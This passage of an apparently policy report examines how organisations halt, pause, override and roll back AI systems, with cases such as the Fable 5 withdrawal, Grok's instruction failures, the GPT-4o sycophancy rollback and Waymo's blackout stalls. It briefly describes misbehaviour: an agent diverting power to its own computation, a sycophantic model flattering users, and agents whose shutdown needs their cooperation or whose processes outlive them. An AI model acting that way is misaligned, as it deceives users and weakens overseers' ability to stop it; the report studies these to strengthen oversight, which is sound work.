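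The payment agent would need its own list of conditions for a safe state. It might be in a safe state when it cannot send more orders by any route, someone has marked every order since 9.00 as queued, sent or settled, a clerk has taken over urgent invoices, and wages are still going out. The logs should also be intact, or nobody will be able to work out which of the 43 payments were wrong.

Most of that list would be useless for another system. For a companion chatbot talking to a person in distress, silence could itself do harm. Under California's proposed PAUSE Act, which did not become law, the safe state for this case would have included a person who takes over. After a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The operator could not have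 described the pause to the user as a punishment.

Stopping a system sometimes does little to make the situation safe. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Even if operators halted the agent completely, the water shortage would continue because the plants would take days to recover. A test that ended when the agent stopped would record a success despite the shortage.

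Most systems have records that need to be preserved when they are halted, and a few lawmakers have addressed this. Chinese rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the relevant records. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would require developers to preserve a halted model's weights and operating data. Cutting the power immediately is probably the worst way to stop a system when such records must be kept.

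### Smaller pauses

If an organisation can only stop everything at once, it may hesitate to pause at all. Smaller pauses cause less disruption, so staff can use them earlier and on weaker evidence.

A rate limit is the mildest option. The wholesaler's agent sent 41 payments in the first 100 minutes, or about 25 an hour. If the wholesaler limited it to 6 an hour, a clerk could investigate for an hour with 6 payments at risk instead of 25, and the agent could still pay suppliers with urgent invoices. A rate limit doesn't help where a single action can be catastrophic.

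A developer can also suspend one customer. Under China's basic safety requirements for generative AI services, providers are to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, while everyone else keeps the service. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to suspend an "identified use pattern", which might involve thousands of otherwise unrelated customers. More broadly, the developer can withdraw one version of a model and leave the others running, or shut down the whole service.

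A company can also pause only the uses of a system that don't meet certain conditions. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, it paused internal activities that used the model without meeting strengthened security controls. Development continued in isolated test environments.

Many of the technical components for such controls already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use, and found that 15 have a technical basis in commercial production, meaning only that a major provider runs the underlying technology. This rating applies when the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the 20 adequate against a state that deploys a model and wants to evade control. The mechanisms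 are also less effective on models that people run on their own hardware.

A selective pause also requires a way to tell the affected cases from the rest. Customers have account numbers and versions have names, so a developer can pause either fairly easily. A use pattern is harder to pause because the developer has to detect it in each request. The June 2026 order to Anthropic depended on nationality, which proved even harder to identify.

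### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it for defensive cyber-security work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security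 threat" but giving no further details.

The well-known 90 minutes was a deadline, which passed at 2.30pm with the models still running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal directive arrived at 5.21pm. It ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Whether the government had the authority to do this is a separate legal question. Anthropic disputed the evidence but complied, and announced that it would disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

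The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9.57pm and 59 seconds. The next attempt failed at 9.59pm, with a message that Fable 5 was not available and that users should switch to Opus 4.8, an older model. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, and almost 9 hours after the telephone call. Axios also reports that users lost access by about 10pm.

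The interval of 4 hours and 38 minutes is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can switch off a model. Company officials were still talking to the administration after they learned that controls were coming, and no published account gives the time when an engineer began the shutdown. The technical step may have taken minutes. Willison's log also covers only one account and one route to one model. It does not show when Mythos 5 went down, or whether the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models cut off their customers at the same moment. The total pause can therefore be timed only roughly, and no figure for its coverage has been published.

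Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could be somewhat selective, since Axios notes that it was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. But a user's country of residence or company name does not show their nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

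This made the pause much larger than the order required. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and every American user lost access along with the foreign nationals. A company could build a nationality check in advance, but it would have to collect identity documents from very many people to prepare for an order that may never come. Failing this measure is therefore not always a sign of poor preparation. An index could reasonably list the groups a developer can separate, such as accounts, countries, versions and uses, and let readers judge which ones matter.

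Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, after the public had been without it for nearly 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed the return the same day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable those routes, and subscribers on some plans could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it.

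Anthropic also changed the model's safeguards before it returned. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so some of the disruption from the pause continued after the restart. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

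Anthropic does not say which of these steps the government required before lifting the controls. Perez describes the restoration as done in sequence and dependent on evidence, and notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restore it. The parties appear to have worked out the terms while the models were down, which probably lengthened the outage. Outsiders also cannot tell, as a result, whether Anthropic met a set standard or negotiated a settlement.

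The wholesaler could write its own restart conditions in advance. It might require that someone has matched every order in the agent's queue against the bank's records, that the cause of the fault is known or the route it used is closed, and that a named manager has signed off on the restart. The agent could then resume in steps: reading invoices without paying them for a day, paying only registered suppliers and only amounts below €500 the next, and returning to its old limit after a week without errors. The first step would reveal any order still in the queue that the bank had already carried out, before the agent paid the supplier a second time.

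## Overriding decisions and redirecting a system that stays in service

Once the wholesaler's payment agent is running normally again, a clerk goes back to checking every invoice above €10,000. The clerk overrides the agent by rejecting a payment or correcting its amount. An override disrupts work much less than a pause, and a company that handles overrides well may seldom need to pause a system. Companies that measure overrides usually count how often reviewers step in, which is poor evidence of whether they step in at the right moments.

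### The override rate

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that people change or reject. Suppose a clerk reviews payments proposed by an AI agent and rejects 4 in every 100. The agent may be wrong 4% of the time, with the clerk catching every mistake, or it may be wrong 15% of the time, with the clerk approving most payments unread. If the rate falls to 1% over the following year, either the agent has improved or the clerk is checking less carefully. A high rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may be bad or the reviewers may distrust a good one.

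The override rate also depends on what reviewers see. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and sorted the systems by how much a person can affect the final output. They range from systems whose output is final to systems whose output a person uses as material for a larger piece of work. In the latter, it is hard to say what would count as an override, since nobody records which suggestions the person ignored.

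Many systems fall between these. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a media platform's filter removes posts automatically when its confidence is high and sends the others to a moderator. Suppose the filter decides 9,000 of 10,000 posts alone, and moderators change 100 of its decisions on the other 1,000. The platform could report an override rate of 10% of reviewed posts or 1% of all posts, and neither figure would include any mistakes among the 9,000. The wholesaler's override rate would likewise leave out any mistakes on invoices below €10,000.

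### Planting known errors

Evaluators can test reviewers by planting known errors in the stream of cases. They need to measure both the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 payments, of which 50 contain planted errors and 950 are correct.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments overridden | 40 | 40 |
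| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Planted errors caught, of 50 | 15 (30%) | 38 (76%) |
| Correct payments wrongly changed, of 950 | 25 (2.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Errors that got through | 35 | 12 |

The two teams have the same override rate, but Team A let through almost three times as many errors and held up more than twelve times as many good payments. An auditor needs to know both how many errors a team catches and how many good payments it holds up, because a team that rejected every payment would catch all 50 errors, but the wholesaler's unpaid suppliers would stop delivering.

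Airport security has used a version of this for years. Software projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray pictures of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards that the weapon was not there. Copying the method takes some care:

- Real cases contain errors that nobody planted, so a change that looks wrong may be right. Somebody who has not seen the reviewer's decision should check a sample of the changes.
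- A duplicate invoice is easier to spot than an account number with one digit altered. Results should therefore be separate for each type of error.
- The company must be able to withdraw each planted error before it takes effect, here before the bank receives the order.
- A rejection has to hold. If the clerk rejects a payment of €14,000 and the agent then submits two of €7,000, the clerk has caught the error without preventing it.

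Choosing how often to plant errors is harder, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed about 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images, and about 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred. If the agent really makes a mistake in one payment out of 200, a test with an error in one payment out of 20 will probably overstate how well the clerks catch mistakes. The wholesaler could plant errors at a lower rate over several months. It could also keep planting them permanently, in which case any extra vigilance they cause is part of how the clerks normally work and should count towards the score.

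### Whether people catch wrong advice

Several experiments are in effect planted-error tests, and their results are mostly discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

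Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

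The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people reject it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 participants to different versions of a task checking AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, and paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. If the wholesaler's clerk must fill in a two-page form to reject a payment but can approve it by pressing one key, the company's procedure discourages rejection in the same way.

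None of these participants was responsible for a real patient or payment, and a clerk who will have to explain a loss might have more at stake. But wrong advice was far more common in the two medical studies than it would be in most working systems, and if Wolfe's result carries over, rarer errors are easier to miss. An organisation that claims its reviewers do better should have to support that claim with its own data.

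### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people are unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. In his view, they lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the official who has the final word, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that official. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment.

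Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be included in such a system not only to catch errors but also to give reasons, slow a process down, keep it going when the machine fails, or treat the affected person with dignity. An official who misses most of an algorithm's errors might still do some of this well. This only partly answers Green, since many of the policies he surveyed justify oversight on the grounds that people can correct mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn that a person may be there mainly to absorb the blame.

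Sarah Sterz and colleagues respond more directly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), arguing that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the system, access to relevant information and self-control, as well as suitable intentions. On this view, an overseer with 20 seconds per case and no access to the underlying file fails because of working conditions, which an employer can change.

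Green is probably right about a duty that an agency can meet by assigning someone to watch. His objection is much weaker against a duty to show that overseers catch a stated share of planted errors, because those tests would supply some of the evidence he asks for. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output, but it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Even a catch rate of 95% would leave his first question open, because a welfare agency whose staff reliably corrected an algorithm might still be using one it should never have bought.

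### Changing how a running system behaves

If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the wholesaler will want to redirect it. It could do this in four ways:

- **New instructions.** It adds a sentence telling the agent to pay only accounts in the register of suppliers.
- **Narrower permissions.** It changes the payment tool so that it rejects any other account.
- **Another model.** It sends invoices from unfamiliar suppliers to a weaker model with fewer powers. Fable 5's classifiers did something similar, as Perez describes, by diverting requests about cyber-security, biology and chemistry.
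- **An earlier version.** It restores last month's agent, a step that engineers call a rollback.

An instruction takes minutes to write but works only if the model follows it. The tool enforces a permission whatever the model does, so a permission is safer when the harmful action is easy to define. An instruction may be the only quick option when the harm is hard to define, as with a chatbot's tone.

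Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, shows how correcting a system through its instructions can fail. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, began publishing them, and promised that employees could no longer change them without review. Late on 7 July, an update to separate software began adding old instructions to Grok's usual ones. The old instructions encouraged Grok to be blunt and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI switched off its text replies on 8 July. xAI said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours.

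xAI removed the old instructions, but this correction was incomplete too. Users soon found that a new version, Grok 4, gave its surname as Hitler. xAI explained on 15 July that the model had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the previous week's posts. The company changed the instructions again.

The May correction covered one route by which instructions reached the model, and the July fault arrived by another. A company that wants to know whether it can redirect a system would therefore need to list everything that can add text to the model's input, and check the complete input after the software has assembled it. The surname problem is harder to guard against because Grok's earlier posts had spread across the web, where a corrected system could read them. The wholesaler might have a smaller version of this problem. If the agent has saved a fraudulent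 account number in its notes, replacing the instructions or even the model will not remove it.

### Returning to an earlier version

A rollback looks more dependable, because the organisation already knows how the old version behaves. OpenAI used one in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

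OpenAI first made a fast, partial correction and then a slow, complete one, which seems a sensible order. It had a working earlier version to return to, and it kept ChatGPT running throughout. The 24 hours are a useful figure for how long it takes to redirect a very large service, but they count only from the start of the rollback. Users had been receiving the faulty version since Thursday or Friday, so for many of them the episode lasted about four days.

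OpenAI's user feedback had the same weakness as an override rate, because flattered users are unlikely to press thumbs-down and few complaints would have looked like success. Before the release, a few expert testers said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small group of users who had tried the model and seemed to like it. The update had also introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal helped to cause the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI has said it will add one. Such a test would also be the best way to confirm that a rollback has worked.

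Returning to an old version can bring back old faults. If the wholesaler's supplier had closed a security hole in this month's agent, restoring last month's would reopen it. The accounting system may also have changed since then, so that the old agent writes to fields that no longer exist. An organisation therefore cannot rely on a rollback unless it has recently tested the old version with its current systems.

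Tesla's recall of December 2023 shows the difference between delivering a change and getting its effect. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive while they used Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. The update required no garage visits, and few interventions would score higher on a measure of coverage.

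In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had already received it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse that part. To assess the update, it would have helped to know how many cars installed it, how many kept it fully switched on, and how many drivers then watched the road. The third count is the hardest to collect and the only one that measures safety.

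### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

An organisation that can redirect one agent may not have enough staff to redirect hundreds at once, as Waymo found on 20 December 2025. Its driverless taxis treat a junction with a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country.

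That Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) describes what followed in a filing to the state's utilities commission. Signals started going dark at about noon, and the cars coped for hours. At about 5pm, their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Cars waited at junctions while traffic built up behind them. At about 5.55pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to the depot. The cars could still drive, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) puts the number of dark signals they crossed that day at more than 7,000. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

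The city's own way of getting cars moved failed at the same time. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services in its summary of a March hearing (SFCTA (2026)). An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

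The best-known figure from that night, more than 1,500, is a count of stops. Waymo's filing gives 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11pm and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped repeatedly. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports the figure correctly, but KQED and SFCTA both write of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

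More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but a car that moved off after three minutes counts the same as one that moved off after fifty. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing doesn't include this. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. It had at first treated even the number of stops as confidential, and at a conference in January its representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

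### California's deadlines

California had already passed a law, effective 1 July 2026, that requires operators of driverless cars to keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds (Vehicle Code section 38751, as published in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, 2024). The person who answers must be able to immobilise a car, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. Officials may also send an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that the cars must leave or avoid. The operator then has two minutes to send this instruction to its fleet.

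The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and the law sets no deadline for clearing the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars inside the area must leave and that a company may lose part of its permit for violations, but it gives no deadline for leaving either. A company that sent its instruction after 90 seconds would meet the limit even if twenty of its cars were blocked in a side street and the fire engine was still waiting. A better measure would be the time until the last car has left, along with the number of cars that never left.

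The 30-second rule has a different weakness, because an average can hide a single night of very slow answers. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emergency calls in a year. It answers 9,969 of them in 10 seconds and the other 31, all on the same evening, after half an hour. Its average is 15.5 seconds, about half the legal limit, and it has met the deadline on 99.7% of calls. While California was drafting its rules, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asked for monthly reports on how many calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, or later. Monthly figures would make a bad evening easier to see, though they would still need to show how many cars were requesting help at the time.

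In autumn 2026, California's governor signed another law, SB 1246. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026), it introduces local penalties when a robotaxi blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Companies will also have to report more on their response times and tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028.

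### Capacity when everyone asks at once

What failed in December was capacity: how many cars Waymo could help at the same time without long waits. A simple calculation shows why response times on ordinary days are a poor guide to it. Let N be the number of cars in the affected area, d the minutes each one drives between requests, m the minutes a worker spends on each request, and c the number of workers available. If each car waits R minutes for its request to be dealt with, it makes one request every d + R minutes, so the fleet makes N/(d + R) requests a minute. The workers can finish at most c/m a minute. The first figure cannot stay above the second, so

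R ≥ Nm/c − d

In an invented example, 40 workers each need one minute per request, and during a power cut each car meets a doubtful signal after every ten minutes of driving. Waymo has not published the real numbers. With 400 cars, the formula gives zero, so a request can take as little as one minute. With 800 cars, each request takes at least ten minutes, so every car spends at least half its time stopped in the road. On a normal day, when a car might ask for help once in five hours, the same 40 workers could serve about 12,000 cars with hardly any delay. The average for a normal day would not show that these workers could serve only a few hundred cars without long delays in a power cut.

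The resulting measure is the largest number of systems an organisation can redirect at once within a stated time. For a limit of t minutes, this number is at most c(d + t)/m. In this example, it is 480 cars for a two-minute limit.

By the same formula, doubling the workers to 80 would raise the limit to 960. Telling every car that the power is out, so that each asks for help only once in 40 minutes, would raise it to 1,680 with no extra staff. Waymo has chosen a remedy of this second kind. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said at the March hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, as Wang reports. The company has also set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests. However, the instruction removes a human check from hundreds of cars at once. If the cars handle dark junctions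 less well than Waymo believes, they could all make the same error on the same evening.

A real fleet will probably do worse than the formula predicts, because the formula treats each request as independent. Bryant Walker Smith points out in a commentary for Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so cars had to be moved in a particular order. Each request then takes longer, and capacity falls as the queue grows. Congestion can also delay physical help. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, several robotaxis stalled in traffic again, some reportedly with flat batteries, and tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* (2026). The city has since announced a planned exclusion zone for robotaxis during a waterfront festival.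 With days of notice, a company can keep its cars out by changing a map, so compliance there will be weak evidence that it could clear the same streets in an emergency.

The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers of other AI systems. If the wholesaler's clerk needs six minutes per invoice, the clerk can check ten an hour. If the agent starts sending all its payments for review, at 25 an hour, the backlog grows by 15 an hour, and 120 supplier payments are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The clerk could keep up by spending two minutes on each invoice instead of six. The queue would then stay short, and the override rate might not change at all. The wholesaler would have to plant errors while the clerk was working at that speed to find out how many were getting through.

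## How fast an intervention must be

OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back a sycophantic version of ChatGPT. That was tolerable for a chatbot that flattered people, but it would be far too slow for an agent emptying a bank account. An intervention is fast enough if the time from the start of a fault to the confirmed end of its effects (the intervention time) is shorter than the time from the start of the fault to serious or irreversible damage (the harm time).

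### The five stages of intervention time

Intervention time is the sum of five stages:

- **Detection:** a person or a program notices that something is wrong.
- **Attribution:** staff work out which system is causing it.
- **Decision:** somebody chooses what to do about it.
- **Execution:** the chosen control takes effect everywhere it has to.
- **Verification:** somebody confirms that the effects have ended.

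In the wholesaler's case, detection took 100 minutes, ending when the supplier telephoned. If the wholesaler ordered a halt five minutes later, attribution and decision together took only five minutes.

Suppose an online retailer uses a faster agent to handle returns. It takes 40 actions a minute, such as issuing refunds and changing orders, and one day it starts refunding customers who have returned nothing.

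| Stage | Minutes | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 480 |
| Attribution | 5 | 200 |
| Decision | 15 | 600 |
| Execution | 2 | 80 |
| Verification | 6 | 240 |
| Total | 40 | 1,600 |

The agent reaches 1,600 actions only if it keeps working for all 40 minutes. If the stop works at the first attempt, the agent halts after 34 minutes and 1,360 actions. But the retailer doesn't know whether the stop worked until minute 40, and if it failed, the agent will have kept working for those last six minutes.

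The retailer could cut more of the 40 minutes by deciding faster than by installing a faster switch. If the manager on call decided in 5 minutes instead of 15, the total would fall by 25%, preventing 400 actions. Cutting execution from two minutes to ten seconds would reduce the total by less than 5%, preventing about 73 actions. A demonstration of a stop button usually times only execution, so it would miss 38 of the 40 minutes.

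The stages don't always happen in order. The retailer could suspend refunds before it knew which system was at fault, and finish the attribution later. If a stop fails, staff have to return to an earlier stage, and the repeated stages also count towards the total.

### Harm time and its origin in process safety

The comparison comes from industries where a fault can cause an explosion. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, defines "process safety time" as the interval between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did not act. If a reactor would burst ten minutes after losing its cooling, a sensor has to detect the problem, a controller has to respond and a valve has to finish closing within those ten minutes. Engineers often allow only half the process safety time for this response,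 to leave a margin for error. By that rule, the retailer's 40 minutes would be acceptable only for faults that take at least 80 minutes to do serious damage.

Engineers can calculate how fast pressure rises in a reactor. Harm time for an AI agent is harder to estimate, but a rough figure is possible when losses build up steadily. Let r be the number of actions per minute, q the share that are harmful, v the average loss from each harmful action and L the loss that the organisation regards as serious. Then

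harm time = L / (r × q × v)

Suppose one in 20 of the agent's actions is a wrong refund of €50, and the retailer regards a loss of €3,000 as serious. The retailer loses €100 a minute, so the harm time is 30 minutes and an intervention that takes 40 minutes is too slow. The ten-second switch would shorten the intervention to about 38 minutes, still too long. Deciding in 4 minutes instead of 15 would shorten it from 40 minutes to 29, just within the limit.

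The formula does not work when a single action can do the damage. An agent with permission to delete the retailer's customer database might do so two seconds after the fault begins, and nobody can complete five stages in two seconds. The retailer would have to prevent that action, for example by withholding the permission. Harm time differs from a deadline that somebody sets, such as the 90 minutes the US government gave Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Damage may occur long before or long after such a deadline.

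In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the coding agents that AI companies use internally. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of their methods, which safety engineers developed for complex systems, is to look for commands that are missing, wrong or badly timed. The results include a shutdown command that arrives after the AI has produced something dangerous.

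They derive a set of constraints from such hazards. SC-6a requires the people and programs overseeing an AI system to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out. The intended condition seems to be that intervention time is shorter than harm time, although the wording literally compares a delay with a speed. If the AI is too fast, SC-6b requires the company to slow it down or hold back its outputs until oversight can keep up.

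SC-8b and SC-8c cover an AI system that a company cannot safely shut down because other things have come to depend on it. SC-8b requires the company to notice this and restore its ability to shut down or roll back the system before the system takes any more safety-relevant actions. Once the problem has caused losses, SC-8c requires the company to stop the system another way, such as isolating it from the network or cancelling its credentials, and to remove the dependency before using the system again. SC-8b is probably harder to meet, because a company may not discover the dependency until it tries to shut the system down.

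Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic AI company, so they can show where delays might arise but not how long those delays last in a particular firm. They describe delays at every stage. A warning may go unnoticed in routine data, or a process may have moved to another machine without staff knowing. Approval can take longer than the emergency lasts, a shutdown may need the agent's cooperation, and processes the agent started may keep running afterwards.

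One of the few durations in their public sources is about 30 minutes from the end of an agent's session to a human review. This excludes the session itself, which may be long. If a fault begins in the first minute of an eight-hour session and no real-time control catches it, a person may not see it for eight and a half hours. An agent taking 40 actions a minute would have taken about 19,200 by then.

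### Why the slowest interventions matter most

Suppose a fault does serious damage after 60 minutes. One company always takes between 40 and 50 minutes to intervene, with an average of 45. A competitor takes 20 minutes in 90% of cases, but three hours in the other 10%, when the fault occurs at night and nobody answers the phone. The competitor is faster on average, at 36 minutes, but it intervenes too late in 10% of cases, while the first company always intervenes in time.

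A high percentile, such as the 95th, shows this difference. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 of 100 interventions are complete, and it is at most 50 minutes for the first company and 180 minutes for the competitor. The working definition of intervention capability also requires this figure, because an organisation that claims to succeed within t minutes on 95 occasions in 100 is claiming that its 95th percentile is at most t.

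Companies have to time the whole intervention to find its 95th percentile, because adding up the 95th percentiles of the five stages can be misleading. If the delays are unrelated, the sum will usually be too high, since few interventions are slow at every stage. The sum will be more accurate when delays share a cause, such as staff absences on a public holiday, which may slow detection, decision and execution together.

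For harm time, the low percentiles matter because an organisation is most likely to fail to stop the fastest faults in time. Harm time and intervention time can also be related. An attacker who wants time to work may choose a Saturday night, so that the fault with the shortest harm time occurs when the response is slowest. Comparing the average intervention time with the average harm time would hide both the extremes and this relationship.

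### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The software did not use AI, but the case is useful because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, published a detailed account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

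According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Knight technician missed one of eight servers when installing new code. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the function from the counter that signalled when an order was complete, so when 212 customer orders triggered it, the server kept sending out orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars in unwanted positions. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

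Between 8.01 that morning and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal program at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who read the first one would have had 89 minutes to fix the problem before trading began.

Senior staff detected the problem at the opening, when they saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display each account's limits. The SEC does not divide the 45 minutes into stages, but attribution seems to have taken most of that time. If timing starts at 8.01, detection is the longest stage, at 89 of about 134 minutes, because the e-mails went unread.

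Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the system sent even more orders. This step might have scored well on a test that measured only how fast staff carried it out. Disconnecting the router would have been cruder, but the staff could have done it without knowing what was wrong.

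### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

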